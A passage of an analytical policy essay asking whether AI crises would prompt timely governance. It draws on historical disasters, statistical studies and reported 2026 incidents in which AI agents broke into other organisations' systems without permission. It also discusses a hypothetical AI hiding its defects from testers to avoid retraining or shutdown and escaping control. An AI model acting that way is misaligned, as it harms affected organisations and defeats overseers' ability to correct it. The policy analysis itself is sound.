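| COVID-19 vaccines | Weeks | Weeks to months | No new law needed | Authorised at 10 months | From 10 months |
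| Pandemic Agreement | Weeks | 22 months | 5 years 4 months, without the annex | Not in force | None |

Some of the decision dates are debatable, because a government can announce an intention several times before it commits itself.

Fear clearly sped up many of these responses. The nuclear notification treaty took five months from accident to adoption, compared with nearly three years for the average multilateral treaty. Congress passed the bank rescue in less time than a federal agency usually allows for comments on a draft rule.

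But fear did little to help the three international agreements that required the most of their members. Negotiators spent over three years on the Pandemic Agreement, roughly the average for treaties outside a crisis, and still left out the hardest part. The nuclear safety treaty and Basel III took even longer to come fully into effect. An agreement to limit AI training would impose heavier burdens than any of the three, so it would probably be slow too. A duty to report AI accidents seems more like the nuclear notification treaty, and may be achievable in six months if the guidelines have already been written.

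### What the Chatham House study adds

Wilkinson and colleagues studied some of the same history to find out when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. They chose three crises that differed in global impact, in how much countries depended on one another, and in how governments responded. The 2007–08 financial crisis is their example of forceful central intervention, and COVID-19 is their example of improvisation. WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment, is their example of a response through networks of experts. They mention Chernobyl and September 11 only in passing. They drew on published work and interviews with crisis experts.

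They identify four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- **Framing.** People have to see the event as a shared danger that justifies exceptional measures. If they see an isolated fault, they will expect someone to fix the fault.
- **Legitimate authority.** Power tends to concentrate in a crisis. When others accept the people who hold it, decisions come fast, and when they don't, the response stalls.
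- **Existing pathways.** Somebody needs a legal mandate, a forum or an emergency procedure through which to turn a decision into action.
- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the important players must keep wanting the reform after the emergency to stop others from undoing it.

On the third factor, they conclude that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". The table mostly supports this. The 1986 nuclear treaties grew out of earlier guidelines, the Financial Stability Board out of a forum, and the test ban out of five years of talks. The clearest exception is the federal airport screening agency, which was domestic and had a simple job. The hotline was also new, but it was very small.

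WannaCry is the case most like an AI accident. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted many British hospitals. By that evening a researcher working independently had stopped its spread by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. The emergency was over before any international body could have called a meeting. Britain then centralised its handling of cyberattacks. Very little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a procedure ready.

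Three cases cannot show which of the four factors matters most. Wilkinson and colleagues drew the factors from the same crises they use to illustrate them, and they looked only at events serious enough to count as crises. Statistical studies are better suited to showing whether disasters change policy on average. Success is also hard to define. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to the financial crisis as a success, while acknowledging that people still dispute that judgment and that poorer countries had little say in the rules.

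Chernobyl also fits poorly with their conclusion that agreement should be easier when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally and harder when someone can be blamed. Everyone knew whose reactor had exploded, and most of the radioactivity fell on the Soviet Union, yet states agreed on two treaties within five months. One possible reason, according to GAO, is that criticism softened once the Soviet government promised a full account at a conference that August. Blame may therefore hinder agreement less when the country at fault opens its records. After an AI disaster, agreement could depend heavily on whether the United States or China was willing to do that, and whether the company involved would let it.

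AI has less institutional groundwork in place than nuclear power had at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The IAEA already had the authority to convene experts and guidelines for them to work from. AI has national testing institutes and some voluntary codes, but no international body with comparable membership and authority. If an AI crisis happened next year, the world would probably be less ready to negotiate than it was after Chernobyl.

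### When there is no time afterwards

All of these institutions came too late for the crisis that caused them. The notification treaty did nothing for people near Chernobyl, and the airport screeners hired after September 11 could not stop that day's hijackers. The institutions were still useful because there would be other reactors and flights. If the first major AI disaster kills everyone, or leaves AI systems in control that nobody can remove, there will be no later disaster for a new institution to prevent.

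We can learn from past crises how fast institutions can move after a survivable disaster, but not how likely a future disaster is to be survivable. Every crisis on record is one that people survived and wrote about, so a list of past crises will always suggest that societies get a chance to respond.

The inequality *s* + *L* < *R* applies here too. If work on an institution starts only when the crisis comes, at time *c*, and then takes *L*<sub>c</sub>, the institution is ready before the point of no return if

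*c* + *L*<sub>c</sub> < *R*.

Suppose the point of no return is three years away. A body as easy to build as federal airport screening takes 14 months, so the crisis would have to come within the next 22 months. For something like the hotline, the crisis could come as late as about 25 months from now. For a treaty as slow as the one on nuclear safety, even a crisis tomorrow would be too late. If the disaster is itself the point of no return, *c* equals *R*, and any institution built in response would come too late.

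An AI disaster that people survive could still leave them less time to write rules than Chernobyl did. AI developers might release several stronger models in the time diplomats took to draft treaties in Vienna, whereas the Soviet reactors did not become more powerful during those talks. COVID-19 is a mild example of this problem because the virus kept changing, and vaccines designed for the first strain protected less well against infection by later ones. A government could avoid some of this by stopping the most dangerous work while it writes the rules, but it would need the power to do so and a way to check that the work had stopped.

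The Cuban missile crisis gives more hope, because it suggests that a near miss can be enough to make governments build institutions. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had lived through the crisis and knew how close it had come to nuclear war. An AI near miss might happen inside a company, where a few engineers understand it and have commercial reasons to say little. Politicians who heard about it later might reasonably doubt that it had been dangerous.

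### Law made in a hurry

Speed can also produce bad law. After September 11, many members of Congress had no time to read the final Patriot Act before voting on it. One section made it easier for investigators to demand business records. The government later relied on it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme that year, almost fourteen years after passing the act.

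Legislators had seen some of the danger and set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made most of them permanent, which shows that an expiry date can make legislators review a law without leading them to change it.

Rules written after a disaster also tend to fit that disaster. After the September 2001 hijackings, regulators required cockpit doors that an attacker could not break down. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind such a door and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The rule could still have been right, since the doors may well have prevented hijackings, but the regulators who wrote it were not thinking mainly about the threat from pilots. If the first AI crisis is a cyberattack, the law that follows may restrict hacking tools but not the training of more capable models.

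Broad drafting is sometimes better than precise drafting. The bank rescue law was also hasty and broad, but its breadth proved useful. The Treasury had asked for the money mainly to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks it decided that buying shares in the banks would work better, and the law allowed it to switch. An AI emergency law would need to give officials similar discretion to correct their mistakes, though they could also abuse that discretion. Courts and independent inspectors can limit the abuse if they understand the technology well enough to notice it.

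A bad law is sometimes better than none. If a catastrophe is close, a clumsy temporary halt on the largest training runs might be justified, even if legislators have to rewrite it six months later. A hasty law is riskier when it looks like a solution. It can use up the public's willingness to act, and companies that have paid to comply with it may resist replacing it with a better one.

### Smaller incidents first

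The main reply to the objection about time is that smaller AI disasters will probably come before a large one. Companies release weaker systems before stronger ones, and weaker systems should fail in ways that people can survive. Each failure would then be a chance to build some of the institutions that are needed.

In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government had been short of tests, so it created a procedure for approving new ones in an emergency. In 2020 it used this procedure to approve a COVID-19 test within a week of the WHO declaring a global health emergency. Because of the earlier, small outbreak, South Korea had working capacity that most other countries lacked.

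Nuclear power is a more doubtful example, because a smaller accident led to useful preparation that did not prevent a larger one. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation. According to GAO, it persuaded more countries to share what they learned from running reactors and shifted the IAEA's attention towards how operators ran existing plants. Over the next few years, the IAEA set up a system for reporting incidents and began sending teams of experts to plants that invited them. But countries agreed to binding treaties only after Chernobyl, and no IAEA team had inspected the Chernobyl reactor before the accident.

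A closer warning came in 1975, when part of the core melted at a plant near Leningrad that used the same type of reactor as Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities kept the accident secret, even from people who ran similar reactors. An AI company that hides a serious failure could likewise prevent its competitors from learning from it, which is a good argument for laws that make companies report incidents.

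People may also draw the wrong lesson from small incidents. If ten AI failures in a row are manageable, the public may conclude that AI failures always will be. Governments may fix each fault separately, as organisations did when they installed Microsoft's patch after WannaCry, and never ask whether the faults share a cause.

The most serious doubt is that, unlike a reactor, a capable AI system with goals its makers did not intend might have a reason to hide its defects until it can do the most harm. If it tried to escape their control and failed, they would retrain it or shut it down. Such a system could behave well through every test without causing a small accident that people could learn from. Its predecessors would probably be less skilled at hiding, though, and testers looking for deception might catch some of them.

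## Statistical studies of policy change after disasters

All five crises in the case histories led to new rules or institutions, which is a large part of why people still write about them. Crises chosen for their results can show how quickly a response came, but not how often crises lead to one.

Choosing cases by outcome can also make an irrelevant factor look important. Suppose ten of 100 disasters lead to a new institution, and in nine of those ten a draft was ready beforehand. A historian who studies only the ten will conclude that drafts matter a great deal. But if a draft was also ready in 81 of the other 90, the success rate was 10% both with a draft (9 of 90) and without one (1 of 10). The observation that quick responses to past crises mostly built on earlier work has this weakness.

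Another difficulty is that a law may follow a disaster without being caused by it. Debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire in 1969, and Congress passed the Clean Water Act three years later. Congress might have passed it without the fire. To estimate the average effect of disasters, researchers have to include the disasters after which nothing changed, and compare all of them with places or times that had no disaster.

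### Three theories of sudden change

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why a blocked policy suddenly passes, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, the public's sense of what needs fixing, specialists' proposals and the political mood develop largely separately. A policy can pass during the short periods when the three come together, which Kingdon called policy windows. A disaster can make people notice a problem, but a policy still needs a workable proposal and enough votes to pass.

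In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events, and concluded that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska did visible damage, and outrage over it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The accident at Three Mile Island did less tangible harm and had less concrete results, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. An AI system that wiped hospital records would probably be more like the oil spill, while one that engineers caught deceiving its testers would be more like Three Mile Island.

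In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. Usually a small circle of officials, companies and specialists runs each area of policy while others pay little attention. When attention shifts, outsiders get involved and policy can change a great deal in a short time. This supports the counterclaim, but it also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because the average effect could be close to zero if most shocks do nothing and a few transform a whole field.

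### Congress after five environmental disasters

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) tested whether disasters made members of the US House of Representatives more willing to vote for environmental protection. The five disasters were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the gas leak that killed more than 2,000 people at Bhopal in India, and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Kahn collected House votes on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of these came soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the same danger. Kahn compared each member's votes on the fifteen with their votes on other environmental measures that year, so a member's general views could not explain any difference.

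On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the bills linked to disasters. Kahn's explanation is that these bills were more ambitious. Their sponsors had voted for the environment about 73% of the time over the whole period, compared with 57% for the sponsors of other bills. It seems that committed environmentalists saw an opportunity and proposed more than their colleagues would accept. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record, most of the 5.4-point gap disappeared.

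Individual disasters differed greatly from the average. Members were 15 points more likely to support the Love Canal measures than other environmental measures in the same year, but 27 points less likely to support those after Chernobyl. Members who took no corporate donations became somewhat more likely to vote for the disaster bills, but every ten percentage points of a member's funding that came from corporations reduced that likelihood by about 7.5 points. AI companies have plenty to spend on elections, so their donations will probably reduce support for strict AI laws in a similar way.

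Attention rose quickly and then faded. Three Mile Island was mentioned 52 times in hearings of the Congress sitting at the time of the accident, and three times in hearings of the Congress four terms later. *The New York Times* stopped covering each disaster within about three years. A bill that took three years to draft would therefore reach Congress when few people were still thinking about the accident that prompted it.

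Kahn's results apply more to contested measures than to widely supported ones, because the votes come from an environmental group's scorecard, which leaves out most bills that nearly everyone supports. The data omit, for example, the House's 350 to 10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend more on training nuclear inspectors. Five famous disasters are also a small sample. The results are compatible with the case histories, in which governments quickly agreed on modest measures and fought over expensive ones.

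### Mass shootings and state gun laws

American gun policy allows a better test, because shootings happen in some states and not others. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills from the fifty states over 25 years, 3,199 of which became law. They compared the change in a state's legislation in the year after a mass shooting with the change in other states at the same time. They counted shootings in which at least four people died, excluding those connected with gangs or other crimes and most killings within families. The timing of such shootings is close to random, so the shooting probably caused any difference between the states.

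A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills by about 15%, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The number of gun laws rose by 9%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The outcome of the bills depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11% (could be chance) |
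| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7% (could be chance) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | +115% | Fall (could be chance) |
| Laws tightening restrictions | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The clearest effect on the law was thus the opposite of what most people who call for action after a shooting want. Republican legislators saw the problem differently. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state let teachers carry guns in schools, and one supporter argued that this would let good people stop bad ones.

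The size of the legislative response depended little on the total harm. Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of American gun deaths. By a rough estimate, a single death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Slow or scattered harms from AI may likewise prompt much less legislation than one dramatic failure.

Luca and colleagues had people read summaries of the laws to judge whether each tightened or loosened restrictions. The readers disagreed so often that only 37% of the laws could be used in that part of the analysis, which could therefore have missed a modest effect on tightening. The method also cannot detect the effect of a shooting that changed policy in every state at once, as the most notorious ones may have. In one exception to the partisan pattern, legislatures controlled by either party passed more laws tightening restrictions after shootings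 that killed ten or more people. This finding rests on only eleven cases, but it is a reason to think that a very large shock can sway people whom a smaller one would not.

Gun control advocates may also have become better at pushing for policy change after shootings. In an interview with UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected them to have specific policies ready after future ones, unlike earlier campaigners. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions, so a law may still meet local resistance after it passes.

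### Floods, storms and earthquakes

Shootings divide Americans along party lines. Natural disasters are less divisive, so one might expect them to lead more reliably to better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni et al., 2021) looked for this effect in 85 countries. Under a UN agreement, governments had scored their own progress on 22 tasks, such as early warning, from one to five. The study measured how each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. It then tested whether scores rose more in countries whose disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent or severe by their own historical standards.

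The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by their number, deaths, people affected or money lost. Yet about three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement. Someone writing a case history of one of these countries after a flood could easily have credited the flood with an improvement that was happening in most of the countries.

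Countries with similar experiences also reported different amounts of improvement. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered far heavier losses than usual. Chile reported one of the largest improvements, while Japan reported none, even though its disasters included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant.

Japan's score also shows a weakness in the data. In September 2012, eighteen months after the accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one. General scores that governments give themselves may not reflect a change of that kind. The study also pools all of a country's disasters over several years, and the database includes events that affected as few as 100 people. Most of these were never likely to open a policy window. The result is good evidence against the idea that more disasters steadily produce better policy, but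 much weaker evidence about what one enormous disaster does.

A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), found more of an effect in cities. It matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019. Disasters had a limited effect overall. Expensive ones led cities to prepare for the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics or where officials get their jobs on merit. The number of deaths made little difference. Cities in regions with more disasters took fewer measures against dangers they had not recently faced.

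That last finding fits the cockpit-door rule after September 11, which also guarded against the kind of disaster that had just happened. The evidence is only suggestive, because the cities chose to report their own measures and more than half were in high-income countries.

### Do AI incidents lead to laws?

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that tests whether AI incidents lead to new legislation. The most closely related work describes what happened after incidents but does not compare places that had incidents with places that did not.

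*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news reports. The greatest demand for new laws came after incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system. Four-fifths of these involved deepfakes. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude pictures of their classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and people called for legislation. But many incidents involving systems that big technology companies both built and ran got little or no formal response.

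Richards and colleagues suggest as one explanation that people demand a new law when existing laws leave them nobody to hold responsible. If so, a failure at a well-known laboratory might lead first to lawsuits and an apology. However, the database mostly reflects what English-language media find interesting, and only 48 of the incidents had a recorded response.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to sort the reported responses to 9,705 entries from three such databases. More than three-quarters of the entries they could classify included responses that an existing list of safety measures had no separate category for, such as lawsuits, product restrictions, compensation or denial. But they used only one news article per entry, usually the earliest on file, so a law passed two years after the incident would hardly ever appear.

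The gun study would be difficult to repeat for AI. When a widely used model fails, it fails in every state on the same day, which leaves no unaffected states for comparison. Local incidents such as the one in New Jersey would be easier to study, but the results would apply to deepfake laws rather than limits on training.

### What carries over to AI

A shock seems to produce attention, hearings and bills much more reliably than it produces the law that reformers want. The gun study also gives good evidence that the direction of any new law depends on who is in power. There is weaker evidence that it depends on which proposals are ready. Kingdon's theory and the case histories suggest this, but none of these statistical studies measured whether anyone had a proposal ready.

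A fast response is therefore not enough to support the counterclaim. Suppose a foreign group uses AI to shut down part of the American power grid. One Congress might restrict the most capable models, while another might pay American companies to build stronger ones sooner, on much the same reasoning that led Florida to allow guns in classrooms. Both would have acted quickly, but the second could bring the point of no return closer.

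Policy responses to floods and shootings are an imperfect guide to how governments would respond to an AI disaster. Governments have dealt with floods for centuries and already know most of the remedies, so they learn little from one more. The parties have held firm positions on guns for decades. An AI disaster could change more minds, because fewer people have settled views on AI. Nuclear power, still fairly new in 1979, is a closer match. According to Kahn, support among Americans for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% to 46% in the two months around the Three Mile Island accident, and opposition rose from 30% to 45%. Yet that November the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135.

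These studies also examine governments one at a time, whereas a treaty needs several to respond in the same way. If the United States and China each had a 50% chance of reacting to a crisis with restraint, and decided independently, the chance that both would do so is 25%. Their reactions should be more alike if the crisis alarms both of them. But if it alarms only one, the other could see that country's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

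## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 are a small test of the counterclaim in the case of AI itself. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) being tested for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that about 700 agents took part (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

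Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (EconoTimes, 2026). These incidents were mild compared with Chernobyl or a pandemic, but they alarmed people in Washington.

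### What the US government could already do

On 12 June, a month before the public heard about the Hugging Face incident, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This was the US government's most forceful action of the year. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

In the same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

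If that description is right, the United States acquired some of the powers of a licensing agency within weeks. This is strong evidence against premise 2 if the premise means that such powers always take years to acquire. Officials didn't need a new law from Congress because they could interpret an existing one broadly enough.

Secrecy is the most obvious of the arrangement's several weaknesses. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could work from it and the public could oversee it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot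 tell which tests a model has to pass or how well anyone runs them. The government's testing centre had no permanent head that month, so its power over releases had probably grown faster than its expertise.

The framework also applies only around a model's release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, and a government check in the 30 days before a launch doesn't cover what a company's agents do during the months of training and testing before that. Export controls are an awkward tool too, because they are designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and a model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous even if no foreigner ever uses it.

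### Congress

Some members of the House acted almost at once, and by 23 July they had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

The Senate did not act until 10 September, when Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test reckless and complained that the company had redacted important details from its own report, released in late August. On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models' risks. His request suggests that the agencies still lacked this information at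 least seven weeks after the break-in became public.

The break-in may not have been the only cause of this second burst of attention. Two days before Hawley's letter, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly. Hawley's letter also mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. This fits Guest's view that concern about AI need not come from one dramatic event. It also makes the response hard to time, because if the reaction began with Coxon's resignation, counting from July overstates the delay by nearly two months.

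Senator Bernie Sanders announced the most demanding bill that week. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Representative Greg Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House. Stopping the most dangerous work before creating a regulator would keep the regulator from arriving too late, but it also makes the bill much harder to pass than one that creates a regulator and lets development continue.

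Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Hawley wanted AI companies to be liable for damage their agents cause, which he summarised as "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might already apply, but told the news site Tech Policy Press that relying on them would produce a lot of confusing case law. In his testimony, he urged Congress not to wait years for a complete system of AI governance.

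Marius Hobbhahn also testified. His 2025 plan for short timelines had assumed that no major law would come in time, but by September 2026 he was asking senators for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. He told them that laboratories could fully automate AI research within two years, and he called the year's incidents "our warning shots".

The senators agreed more on the danger than on the remedy. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate freely. That is a good reason to expect China to restrict what agents may do inside the country, but a weaker reason to expect it to limit how capable they become.

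Neither the "kill switch" bill nor the Sanders bill appears to have become law by early December. If this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after September 11, but more than four months after the Hugging Face disclosure it had produced bills, letters and a hearing.

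Congress's record on technology makes this unsurprising. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, and ABC News reports that Congress has done little about it since. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly. Congress was slow to act on technology before the current argument about AI began, and a crisis would have to overcome that habit.

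### Agencies and courts

Agencies that already had powers did more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began investigating over the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

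A subpoena has legal force, unlike a senator's letter. But the FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is better suited to companies that overstate their products' safety to customers than to companies that admit their models are dangerous and continue to build them.

Private groups can also use existing law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on computer access. The group is asking for no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the group wins, the order would bind OpenAI without Congress having to act, though it would mostly repeat what the law already forbids.

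The fastest new rule of the autumn tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department announced it on Monday 16 November. It took effect three days later, on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The federal rules in GAO's sample took about four years on average. Officials must have worked on this one before the announcement, and export controls are exempt from many of the usual steps, but the American government can evidently impose costly AI rules very quickly when it wants to. This rule was meant to slow a rival and did nothing to make American models safer.

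### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion.

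China accepted within the week. After a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements. The Americans promised a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with its next exchange "by November", and the Chinese promised an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange in November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, not for AI far beyond human experts. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both countries had agreed to use the new name. But *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence.

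China and the US reached their agreement much faster than the US and the Soviet Union reached theirs on the Cold War hotline, which they accepted in principle about six months after the Cuban missile crisis. The 2026 proposal came about two months after the shock and was accepted in less than a week. It probably helped that the leaders were about to meet and needed something to announce. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

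The 1963 hotline began working ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed their memorandum. By mid-November 2026, seven weeks after the summit, neither government involved in the AI channel had said who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what a country should do when it receives an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

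A channel can also go unused. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. They also point out that the new arrangement leaves out the companies. This may be its most serious gap, because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does. California's disclosure law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, generally within 15 days. An alert passing from a company to Sacramento and then to Washington might reach Beijing too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

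On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The dialogue may have met quietly, been replaced by the leaders' conversation, or missed its date.

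Trump and Xi reached an understanding about weapons in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent's own account leaves the scope uncertain, since he said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and at another mentioned only major actions. The difference matters because a drone that picks its own target may be part of a minor operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

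At the September 2026 summit, Trump was publicly far more reluctant than Xi to limit AI itself. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he wanted to preserve America's lead. Xi's position doesn't prove that China would accept inspectors, because it is easy for a country that is behind to favour restraint.

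### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the summit and one day before the Senate hearing, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump published the text on social media. It is one page long, with a second page for the signatures.

Each company that trains or deploys the most advanced models is supposed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

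1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
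4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's controls apply during training as well as after release, so on paper it deals with incidents like the one in July better than the June framework does. Its structure is also sensible, and similar to one banks have used for years, in which separate teams take risks, check them and audit the checkers.

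Banks, however, also have supervisors who can punish them, while the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. If an auditor finds that a model is unsafe and the board releases it anyway, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the release.

People disagreed about what the accord was for. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law, but if politicians come to share Sacks's view, the accord could delay a law by making it look unnecessary.

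The agreement may have slightly more force than Trump intended. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and publicly promising an independent audit and then skipping it might count as deception, though nobody has tested this yet. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature may reassure lawyers who worry that these meetings could violate antitrust law, but it does not exempt the companies from that law.

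### What the companies did by themselves

After the break-in, OpenAI slowed the release of a model, investigated and published a report. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also investigated, though Solender and Curi describe those investigations as incomplete and limited in scope. OpenAI did all this without a new law and before Hawley had sent his questions, so the lab-centred strategist can fairly claim that a company acted first.

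Other evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that same day it announced more independent AI products. Basu reports all of this. Altman may be sincere, but delaying a share sale does not require OpenAI to slow its AI development.

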